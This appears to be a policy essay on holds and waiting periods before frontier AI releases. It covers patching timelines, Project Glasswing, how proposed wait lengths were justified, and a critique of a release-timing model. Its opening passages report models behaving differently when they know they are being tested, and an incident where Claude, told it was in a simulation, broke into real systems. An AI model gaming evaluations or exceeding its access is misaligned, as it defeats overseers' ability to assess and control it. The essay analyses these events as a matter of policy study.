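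In March, METR (2026) had already warned that models' awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's assessment of their alignment. This was its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. By October, nobody had a test that could settle the question.

Conversely, a model that mistakes the real world for a test may do things it would otherwise avoid. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told in the partner's tests that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and it then broke into real systems.

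Supporters of a hold can reply that it would create an incentive to build difficult tests. If a company can't sell its model until it has good evidence of safety, a test that provides that evidence is worth a lot of money. This argument is strongest for an approval review and hardly applies to an access window, which ends whatever the tests find. Even under an approval review, the developer profits from a test its model passes, which may not be the most revealing one, so an outsider would have to choose or at least vet the tests.

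OpenAI's slowdown partly supports the reply. The company's own rule kept it from developing Astra at full speed until it had safeguards, and within weeks it had stricter isolation and mandatory monitoring whenever Astra used tools. But its engineers already knew how to build those safeguards. The largest run needed stronger evidence that the model was aligned, and it was still on hold. The AI Security Institute changed how it tests models after something went wrong, with no hold in place.

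A hold of a few weeks can give testers time for red-teaming, new filters and a proper search of the records, provided they have staff and access from the first day. It is much less likely to produce a way of detecting hidden misalignment, since researchers who already had strong reasons to find one didn't manage it between March and October. Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity may eventually help, because they don't depend on what the model writes. That research takes longer than the wait for any one model, but testers can use a test developed during one hold as soon as the next begins.

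## Time for society to adapt

Even a hold too short to show whether a model is misaligned might help people outside the laboratory. A bank can fix its software, and a hospital can rehearse for a cyberattack, without knowing anything about a model's hidden goals. The argument for waiting on their account has four premises:

1. A new model creates harms that people outside the laboratory can reduce.
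2. Reducing them takes time.
3. A hold supplies that time.
4. People use it.

Hardly anyone disputes that society can adapt or that adapting takes time, though the time varies from days to decades. It is much less certain that a waiting period gives the right people that time, or that they use it.

### Adaptation and the adaptation buffer

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. It sorts adaptive measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose criminals use a model to write personalised emails that trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. Keeping staff names and contact details private makes the attack harder to attempt, which is avoidance. Training staff to recognise such emails is defence. If the criminals get in anyway, fake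 documents planted among the real ones make the theft less useful, which is a remedy. For attacks on power grids or hospitals, remedies include backup generators and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

A waiting period changes who has the model and when, so by this definition it isn't adaptation. It can only give society time to adapt, which is also why Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, where a small group gets a model before everyone else.

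In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do. The buffer ends because a capability gets much cheaper to reproduce once someone has reached it. According to Toner, a capability that first needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Trying to prevent its spread permanently would take more and more surveillance and still fail. But Toner supports limited delays, along with better forecasts, which let people start preparing sooner.

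Not every hold lengthens the buffer. A hold before training delays the new capability and probably its imitations too, so the gap between them stays about the same. A hold before release helps defenders much more if they can use the model during it, and can shorten their time with the model if they can't. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from the earlier examples, finishes a model on January 1, and an open-weight model with the same hacking ability appears in mid-July. Barry measured roughly that lag in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If Alder releases its model at once, defenders can use it for six and a half months before criminals get a version without safeguards. If a 60-day hold keeps everyone out, defenders have only four and a half months. If Alder gives defenders the model on January 1 and the public gets it in March, defenders keep the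 full six and a half months. For the first two months, criminals also can't try to get around the safeguards on Alder's model, because they don't have access to it.

Toner limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none adapting to machines smarter than themselves. Toner also doubts that the buffers would be enough if several new dangers arrived within a few years.

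### How a software flaw gets fixed

Software security is the strongest case for a hold, partly because people can count the flaws they fix.

After someone finds a possible flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it, and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers, who are often volunteers if the software is open source, then write and publish a fix, called a patch. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch. This can be slow because, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), technical staff often test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require downtime. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing the details, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner.

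Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview, according to the May update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Organisations take longer to install patches. CPO Magazine reports that the median time was 43 days in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches. Organisations had patched only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited. Verizon's data end in October 2025, before Mythos.

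Two weeks plus 43 days is 57 days, not counting the time needed to confirm and report the flaw. The total is rough because the two figures cover different software, but a 21-day or 30-day access window is too short for most flaws to go through the whole process. A window of 60 to 90 days might be enough for a typical flaw.

Defenders need a head start because attackers have less to do. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and doesn't have to wait for anyone to install a patch. Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. That delay protected organisations that installed patches slowly, though not always for long enough. The WannaCry attack of 2017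 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it.

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that Mythos Preview could cut much of that work to hours. Microsoft's automatic patching service, one of the faster ones, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of an organisation's enrolled devices. If attackers and defenders got such a model on the same day, many attackers would be ready before the defenders had finished patching.

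A head start lets defenders fix old flaws, but every later patch will reveal the flaw it fixes to anyone with a capable model. Organisations therefore have to become permanently faster at installing patches. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has already moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Medical devices and industrial control systems often can't be updated this frequently, because their owners have to wait for fixed maintenance periods.

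By October 29, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For this one task, the buffer after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview lasted at most 205 days.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Its partners in *Project Glasswing* (2026), including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, 63 days later. Although Anthropic did this voluntarily, it comes close to a test of a 60-day hold with early access for defenders.

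By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. In its update, Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

The record is clearer for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results, and Coopersmith (2026) copied its figures as of May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

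| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible flaws found** | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Known to be patched** | 97 | 629 |
| **Reported, with no known patch** | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figures date from 45 days after the launch, which is also the length of the longest access window proposed in Congress in 2026. By then, maintainers had patched only 97 flaws, even though Anthropic had started scanning before the launch. Over the next 164 days, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21 a day, and the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled.

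In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) responded to the May figures by complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic's main explanation was that most reports were still early in their 90-day period and that many more patches would follow. That explanation hasn't held up well. The 90 days had run out by late August for every flaw reported by May 22, and even if all 629 patches in the November count were for those flaws, only 39 percent of the flaws would be patched.

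The count misses some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. Some reports are also wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent of them. Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202. The backlog is therefore less alarming than it looks, but the public evidence of success is also weaker.

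It is also unclear how much of the work required Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 large organisations in May was 262 percent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so some of the rise may have come from extra spending. Only one of the findings sent to the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, turned out to be a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain.

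If older models could have found many of the same flaws, defenders could have started work without Mythos. Restricting Mythos still helped by keeping attackers from using its greater ability to exploit flaws while defenders worked, but nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented.

The work was far from finished in the autumn. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaw disclosures in late October that people in the industry called "Black October". Cyberattack responders were reportedly strained, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working.

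### Biology, schools, courts and jobs

Outside software, the quickest adaptations are usually local decisions or purchases, and the slow ones require new institutions.

| Sector | Possible within weeks | Takes longer | Would a 30- to 90-day hold matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Patching code that the owner controls | Months for many patches and installations; years to replace old devices | Yes, if defenders have the model |
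| **Biology** | Buying protective equipment; updating existing DNA screening | Months for new rules; most of a year or more for a vaccine | A little |
| **Schools** | Changing assignments and local rules | Years for national exams | Only at the right time of year |
| **Courts** | Orders by individual judges | Years for national rules | Hardly |
| **Labour markets** | Emergency payments, if legislators act | Months or years for retraining; a decade or more for some regions | Very little |

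Toner's examples of biological defences include stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease and developing drugs that work against many pathogens. A company that already screens DNA orders could probably update its system within weeks, but writing the rules takes longer. President Biden ordered a federal screening framework in October 2023, and the White House published it the following April. Vaccines take longer still. Even the exceptionally fast Covid-19 effort took from January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, to that December for the first Western authorisation of a vaccine.

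A 90-day hold might therefore give officials time to bring a finished screening rule into force, but it wouldn't be long enough to develop a vaccine. Toner thinks the buffer has already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens, so governments have no reason to wait for a hold before they start adapting. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks in one evaluation, so the buffer has closed for whatever that model can do.

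Schools can react quickly when the decision is local. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT about five weeks after its release in November 2022 and dropped the ban in May 2023. Changing what pupils are tested on takes longer. England announced its reformed GCSE exams in 2013, and pupils first sat them in 2017. For schools, when a hold ends may matter more than how long it lasts. A 60-day hold that moves a release from April to June keeps the new model out of that spring's coursework, but one that moves a release from July to September means teachers can't use the summer to try the model and rewrite their assignments.

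An individual judge can act even faster than a school. In May 2023, within days of news that lawyers in New York had cited cases that ChatGPT had invented, a federal judge in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify how they had used such tools. The federal judiciary didn't publish a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence for comment until August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. A 90-day hold is too short to affect a process that slow.

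Governments can send money to workers much faster than workers can adjust to a changed labour market. In March 2020 Congress expanded unemployment benefits two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. But the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that wages and employment stayed depressed for at least a decade in American regions hit by competition from Chinese imports. A single waiting period cannot cover an adjustment that long. Scheduled waiting periods before each new model might help more because they would slow every generation, though workers would then face fewer but possibly larger changes.

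Bernardi and colleagues warn that mass unemployment could cause instability that is harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. This is a good reason to prepare early, but legislators are unlikely to design a new system of income support in the 90 days before a model's release.

### Preparing for a model nobody can use

People may not use a waiting period to prepare. According to Verizon's figures, organisations leave most of the flaws on the government's list unpatched even when criminals are already exploiting them. A hospital that hasn't responded to a known attack is unlikely to reorganise because of a model it has only read about. A teacher can't learn from a news report which assignments a new model will make pointless.

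Public notice can help if it includes clear instructions. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the alliance called for a response from the whole of society, but a small company would need more specific instructions. Anthropic gave more useful advice in its May update, telling organisations to install patches faster, require more than one form of identification at login and keep thorough logs, none of which requires access to Mythos.

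Anthropic also says that Project Glasswing led many organisations outside it to check their own code with models already on sale. In three weeks, customers of its security product used one of those models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, roughly 30 times the rate at which maintainers patched the open-source flaws on the dashboard. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. People can evidently do a good deal to prepare for a model they can't use, as long as they have a weaker one and control the software that needs changing.

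### Who gets the head start

Early access also favours whoever receives it. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Project Glasswing limited Mythos to a few major technology companies. JPMorganChase could use it to secure its systems while most other banks waited. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners, sell security products to companies that didn't have access.

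When a partner fixes Linux, everyone who installs the patch benefits, but outsiders gain much less when it fixes its own internal software. They can even end up worse off, because attackers can use a burst of new patches to find flaws in the machines of anyone who is slow to install them. Some of the work also falls on volunteers. Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

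Widening access in stages reduces the unfairness but takes time. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the roughly 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of those expected to need access. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify, and in November OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a cybersecurity model with its own programme for trusted defenders. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can help choose the early partners, which could make the list fairer or simply more political. Publishing the selection criteria would make it easier to tell which.

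Access is of little use to maintainers who have no time to write patches. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Maintainers can use the credits to have the model write patches, but someone still has to check and release each one. At the pace maintainers managed between May and November, another 30 days of waiting would have added about 97 patches. Paying enough people to double that pace over the same months would have added more than 500.

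Funding can also start before a dangerous model exists. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which paid for work to protect infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws. That funding didn't require a waiting period, and people who oppose restrictions on AI models could support it too.

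## How the length of the wait has been justified

Few proposed waiting periods have lengths calculated from the time a protective measure takes. For example, a legislator who wanted a wait to protect software could start from the roughly 57 days it takes to patch a typical serious flaw and install the fix. Some proposed lengths came out of political bargaining, and others reflect a regulator's workload, a comparison with other industries, an estimate of how long a lead will last, or a formal model of the best time to launch.

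| Length | Where it appears | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 90 days** | May draft of Trump's executive order | A wish for more thorough testing, which doesn't explain the number |
| **14 days** | Counter-proposal from some AI companies | Bargaining |
| **Up to 30 days** | The signed order | Bargaining |
| **21 days** | Warner's July bill | No reason in the section that sets it |
| **45 days** | Warner's September bill | No known reason |
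| **Six months** | Review period in *Rolling Thresholds* | The regulator's workload |
| **Nine months** | AI Futures Project's rule on research use | A best guess |
| **30 days, extendable** | US merger law | Time to pick out the deals that need investigation |
| **6 or 10 months** | US drug-review goals | Reviewers' workload and the cost of delay to patients |

### From 90 days to 30

President Trump was due to sign the executive order on May 21, 2026, with a voluntary access window of up to 90 days. Sources quoted by KRDO said some AI companies wanted a shorter window, such as 14 days. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, saying the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening. The industry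 was divided, though, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting.

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the companies argued a 90-day review would be too burdensome for a rapidly evolving industry. Trump accepted 30 days after concluding that enough of the industry would go along with it. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter window while others pushed to make the testing mandatory. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found only one other notable difference, an added role for the Secretary of Commerce.

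The closest thing to a technical reason for the 90 days comes from a former federal official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The official said that agencies had relied on a lot of "hand holding" and explanation from the companies in earlier evaluations, and that the government now felt ready to test a model alone. That is a good reason for a longer window than before, but it doesn't explain why the window should be 90 days rather than 60.

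The draft's stated purpose could have supported a better argument for 90 days over 30. According to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, the early access was meant to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". A typical fix takes 57 days, so it could be finished within 90 days but not within 30. The published accounts of the negotiations don't mention anyone making this argument.

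One industry source objected that the 90 days might stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. But that problem comes from exclusive access, and the drafters could have solved it by letting allies test at the same time.

A number reached by bargaining can still be sensible. Developers can ignore a voluntary window, so 30 days that they accept may produce more testing than 90 days that they refuse. That defence doesn't work for a compulsory window, such as the 21 days in Warner's July bill in the U.S. Senate. The section that sets the 21 days gives no reason for that length, although the National Security Agency would run its own tests in that time, and operators of critical infrastructure would be able to try the model against their systems in a secure test-bed before its release. Two months later, Warner's second bill more than doubled the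 window. Testing is unlikely to have become twice as slow in between, but the break-ins that companies disclosed over the summer may have persuaded the bill's drafters that reviewers needed longer.

### The regulator's workload

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* justifies its six-month review on the grounds that the regulator needs time to evaluate the models. The period could be shorter if the regulator can do this reliably in less time. People can check this kind of justification by timing the evaluations. Six months is about twice as long as METR's slowest published review in 2026, though METR was not testing every frontier company's new model at once.

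Basing the length of the wait on workload rewards a slow regulator. An agency with half the staff can claim to need twice the time, and the developer and its customers bear the delay. *Rolling Thresholds* instead treats its overall pace as a trade-off between safety on one side and usefulness and compliance on the other.

### Mergers and medicines

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it. Before the act, the agencies often sued after a merger had gone through, when the two businesses were hard to separate.

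Thirty days is enough to read the filing and decide whether the deal needs a closer look. In most years only about 2 or 3 percent do. For those, the agencies send a second request for documents, and the wait usually lasts until 30 days after both companies have complied. These investigations often take most of a year. If the agencies still object, they have to go to court. The initial wait is only 15 days for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers cash directly to shareholders, because a longer delay would give the target's managers time to defeat the bid.

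The FDA's review times depend more on staff. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the agency fees, and in return it commits to review goals. The goal is now ten months for a standard application and six for a drug that would significantly improve on existing treatments. The second goal is shorter because patients lose more by waiting for a better drug. For most drugs with a new active ingredient, the clock starts after a 60-day check of the application, so the totals are twelve and eight months. The agency and the industry renegotiate the goals and fees every five years.

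Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data.

Neither merger review nor drug review is a good guide to how long an AI wait should be. Merger officials mostly study documents and markets, and drug reviewers mostly study trials the company has already spent years running. Reviewers of an AI model may have to run the tests themselves, and some of those tests don't exist yet. Trump's order has the same 30-day wait as merger law but no second stage. The two stages would be more useful to copy than the 30 days, because they let most deals through quickly and keep the long wait for the few that look harmful.

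### How long a lead lasts

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones in raw capability. If American development halted, the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from training on American models' outputs and using American algorithms. It concludes that the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

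An estimate like this limits the total delay across all generations of models but doesn't determine how long any one wait should be. If a law stopped all capability work for 90 days before each generation, four generations would use up the whole year. Most of the holds under discussion would use up much less, because they let work on the next model continue. The estimate would need regular revision as the gap changed.

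The nine-month rule doesn't come from this estimate. The group calls "perhaps 9 months" its best guess and models the rule's effects, but doesn't explain how it chose the number. Nine months is longer than the estimated lead in raw capability, but the two are consistent because the rule delays only the use of new models in AI research.

For software security, the lead that matters is the one defenders have over criminals. Open-weight models trail frontier models by six or seven months, so a hold much longer than that would keep a model from the public after criminals had something similar.

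### What one more week is worth

A hold should last as long as the expected harm avoided by waiting another week outweighs the benefits and lead lost in that week, and no longer. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the imaginary company Alder has finished a model with a 2 percent chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, so the expected harm from releasing it now is $1 billion. Each week of delay costs $50 million, of which $40 million is benefits that customers go without and $10 million is the value of the lead Alder loses. Each week of testing and repair removes 20 percent of the remaining risk.

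The first week of waiting avoids $200 million of expected harm and the second avoids $160 million. The seventh avoids $52 million, slightly more than it costs, but the eighth would avoid only $42 million, so Alder should release the model after seven weeks. More generally, suppose *H* is the expected harm at the start, *r* is the share of the remaining risk that each week removes, and *C* is the weekly cost. After *n* weeks, waiting another week is worthwhile if *rH*(1 − *r*)ⁿ is greater than *C*.

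| Remaining risk removed each week | Harm avoided in week 1 | Best wait | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | $20 million | None | $1,000 million |
| **20%** | $200 million | 7 weeks | $210 million |
| **60%** | $600 million | 3 weeks | $64 million |

The best wait is longest when safety work proceeds at a moderate speed. If the work is very fast, it is soon finished, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the delay. That doesn't make the model in the top row safe to release. If its expected harm exceeds all the good it could do, Alder should never release it, and the weekly comparison can't show whether this is the case.

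A week-by-week comparison of costs and benefits also goes wrong if safety progress comes all at once. Suppose a new filter takes six weeks to build and then removes 80 percent of the risk. Waiting the first five weeks would avoid no harm, so the comparison would favor releasing the model immediately, even though waiting all six would cost $300 million and avoid $800 million of expected harm.

### Models of optimal timing

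Economists and philosophers have worked out versions of this rule for much larger stakes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching an AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Its main calculation counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes that a successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. On those assumptions, a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone would still slightly increase life expectancy, since 3 percent of 1,400 is 42.

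Bostrom then assumes that safety work reduces the risk over time. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 1 percent of its current level each year, the best choice is to launch at once. The best wait is 2.6 years if the risk falls by 50 percent a year, and nine and a half months if it falls by 99 percent. As in Alder's table, the best wait is longest when the risk falls at an intermediate rate.

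A more detailed version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that safety research speeds up once the finished system exists and researchers can study it. It assumes very fast progress for 0.3 years, fairly fast progress for another year and slower progress after that. In most scenarios, the best plan is then to pause for months or a few years between building the system and deploying it. But these lengths depend largely on the assumptions. In 32 of the 44 cases where this version favours a pause, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed phases does, so a different assumption about when safety research slows down would give a different pause.

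Other assumptions matter at least as much. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 33 percent instead of 97. In one case, with a 50 percent starting risk and 1 percent yearly progress, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years if each future year is valued 3 percent less than the one before. Counting future generations could justify much longer delays, but Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) takes humanity's survival as the goal and concludes that delay tends to help if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks, some of which a superintelligent AI could reduce.

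Bostrom's paper finds that reaching the finished system sooner than expected is often best, which counts against holds before training. Haggstrom, a critic of rapid AI development, reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. But Bostrom doesn't claim that any particular policy follows, and he warns that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause when it would help.

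*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024) examines how long society should run a dangerous AI, not how long to wait before using it. In its model, the AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society should stop running it when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones puts that value at about six in the United States today. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the ratio is ten, so it is worth running the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2 percent, the ratio is five, which is already below today's value, so society should never switch the AI on.

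In Jones's model, if running the AI carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, how long society should run it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster, as many economists assume, society should run it for only four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. In a second version, where society decides once whether to adopt the AI, the highest acceptable risk rises from about 5 percent to 29 percent if the AI also halves the death rate. Jones leaves out the safety progress that could be made while waiting, which is the main reason for a hold, and calls the yearly risks "completely made up".

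Both papers are about AI that might end ageing or cause human extinction. A successor released 49 days after the last model will usually do neither, so the papers can't justify choosing a 30-day wait over a 90-day one. They are more useful for showing that the best length depends mostly on how quickly the risk falls during the wait, which nobody has measured for a real frontier model.

### Why a fixed number ages

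If AI progress becomes four times faster, a 90-day wait covers as much progress as 360 days did before. The gap between releases has already shortened by almost that factor. Ninety days was about half the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier models in 2023, and nearly twice the median gap in early 2026.

That doesn't necessarily make 90 days too long. If a week's delay costs Alder and its customers four times as much, and nothing else changes, the benefit of even the first week of waiting only matches its cost. But faster progress may also make each new model more dangerous. If the expected harm rises fourfold as well, the best wait is still seven weeks. If AI tools also speed up the safety work enough to remove 60 percent of the remaining risk each week, the best wait falls to three weeks.

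A law could set the wait according to the pace of releases, for example at half the median gap between models. That would have meant 85 days in 2023 and about 25 in early 2026. Developers would probably like such a rule, but many organisations still can't install a patch in 25 days, however fast AI improves. It might be better to let the regulator change the length of the wait after giving notice, an option that *Rolling Thresholds* lists as an open question for its own limits.

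### A fixed date or a test result

A wait can end when the evidence is good enough instead of on a date set in advance. Bostrom compares the two approaches by adding safety tests to his model, with the true risk unknown at the start. A riskier system is more likely to fail each test, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In all eight scenarios, responding to the results of even these weak tests gives a better expected outcome than a fixed date. In one, the average wait grows from 3.9 years to just over five, and the average risk at launch falls from about 23 to 21 percent. In another, the wait shrinks by about two years and the risk rises slightly. The benefit depends on decision-makers acting on the results.

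The best length of wait also depends on the tests. Suppose half of the models that Alder might build are harmless and the other half carry an expected harm of $2 billion, so the average is still $1 billion. If a reliable test gives its result after two weeks, Alder can release a harmless model then and keep working on a dangerous one for ten weeks in total, which is the best wait at that level of harm.

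| Rule | Average wait | Average cost of waiting | Average expected harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed seven weeks** | 7 weeks | $350 million | $210 million | $560 million |
| **Ends on a reliable test** | 6 weeks | $300 million | $107 million | $407 million |
| **Ends on a test that every model passes** | 2 weeks | $100 million | $640 million | $740 million |

A reliable test is safer and faster than the fixed date, but a test that every model passes is worse than waiting seven weeks with no test. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that the tests for hidden misalignment available in 2026 may have been closer to the kind every model passes.

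## How developers would respond to a mandatory delay

The calculations for Alder assumed that a waiting period changes only the release date. But a developer that knows a wait is coming can also change when it submits a model, what it submits and what it does while waiting. Qi (2026) argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that any mandatory delay would therefore backfire, because developers would rush and the public would get worse models. The paper's equations don't support this conclusion, which would otherwise count heavily against every hold that begins when a developer declares its model finished. Developers do have other ways to weaken a hold.

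### Qi's release-timing game

Two firms start developing a model at the same moment. Its quality *q* rises with development time *t*, quickly at first and then more slowly, and each firm chooses when to release. The first to release gets a share *α* of the market, which is more than half, and the second gets the rest. A firm that releases at time *t* earns

exp(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*)) × *s*

where *v* is the value customers place on a model of that quality, *s* is the firm's market share and *r* is the discount rate, which makes later profits worth less.

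A firm without a rival would wait until quality was improving too slowly to make up for the discounting. Call that date *t*ₘ. A firm with a rival can't safely wait so long, because the rival could release slightly earlier and take the larger share. Each firm therefore brings its date forward until going first is worth no more than going second. That happens at the date *t*∗ for which

*α* × exp(−*rt*∗) × *v*(*q*(*t*∗)) = (1 − *α*) × exp(−*rt*ₘ) × *v*(*q*(*t*ₘ))

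Suppose that quality after development time *t* is *q* = 1 − exp(−*t*), value equals quality, the discount rate is 0.1, and the first firm to release gets 60 percent of the market. A firm on its own would release at time 2.40, with a quality of 0.91. A firm that releases second, at time 2.40, earns 0.286. The first firm earns the same by releasing at about 0.72, when quality is 0.51, so competition cuts development time by 70 percent.

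Qi has both firms releasing at *t*∗, which doesn't quite follow. If they split the market at 0.72, each earns only 0.238, so either firm would do better by waiting until 2.40 and letting the other release first. The game therefore predicts one early release and one late one, which weakens Qi's evidence that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models in November 2025.

Qi then adds a mandatory delay *D* between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it, during which the firm cannot improve the model. According to the paper, firms respond by announcing at *t*∗ − *D*, so that they can still release at *t*∗. With a delay of 0.3, they would announce at 0.42, when quality is only 0.34. The public would get a worse model at the same time as before.

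### Checking the proof

Under the delay, a firm that announces at time *a* earns exp(−*r*(*a* + *D*)) × *v*(*q*(*a*)) × *s*. The factor exp(−*rD*) comes from the delay and is the same whether the firm goes first or second, so it cancels out when the firm compares the two payoffs. This leaves the original condition, whose solution is *t*∗. Firms should announce at 0.72, as before, and release at 1.02 with quality still at 0.51.

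Qi performs this cancellation in the appendix, dividing both sides by exp(−*rD*) to recover the original condition, but then concludes that firms announce at *t*∗ − *D*. No step justifies subtracting *D*, and the shorter proof in the main text only asserts it. The example confirms the error. A firm that went first by announcing at 0.42 would earn 0.191, while one that let its rival go first and announced at 2.40 would earn 0.278, so neither firm would want to announce as early as 0.42.

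The formula *t*∗ − *D* is correct for a different rule that lets firms keep improving the model while they wait. Profit then depends only on the release date, so firms give notice 0.3 earlier and release the same model on the same day as they would without the rule. In the stated game, the delay then has no effect unless it is longer than *t*∗, although Qi expects quality to rise in this case.

| | Notice | Release | Quality |
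|---|---|---|---|
| **No delay** | None | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| **Delay of 0.3, frozen design, as Qi concludes** | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| **Delay of 0.3, frozen design, from the stated payoffs** | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| **Delay of 0.3, improvement allowed** | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| **Best minimum standard** | None | 2.64 | 0.93 |

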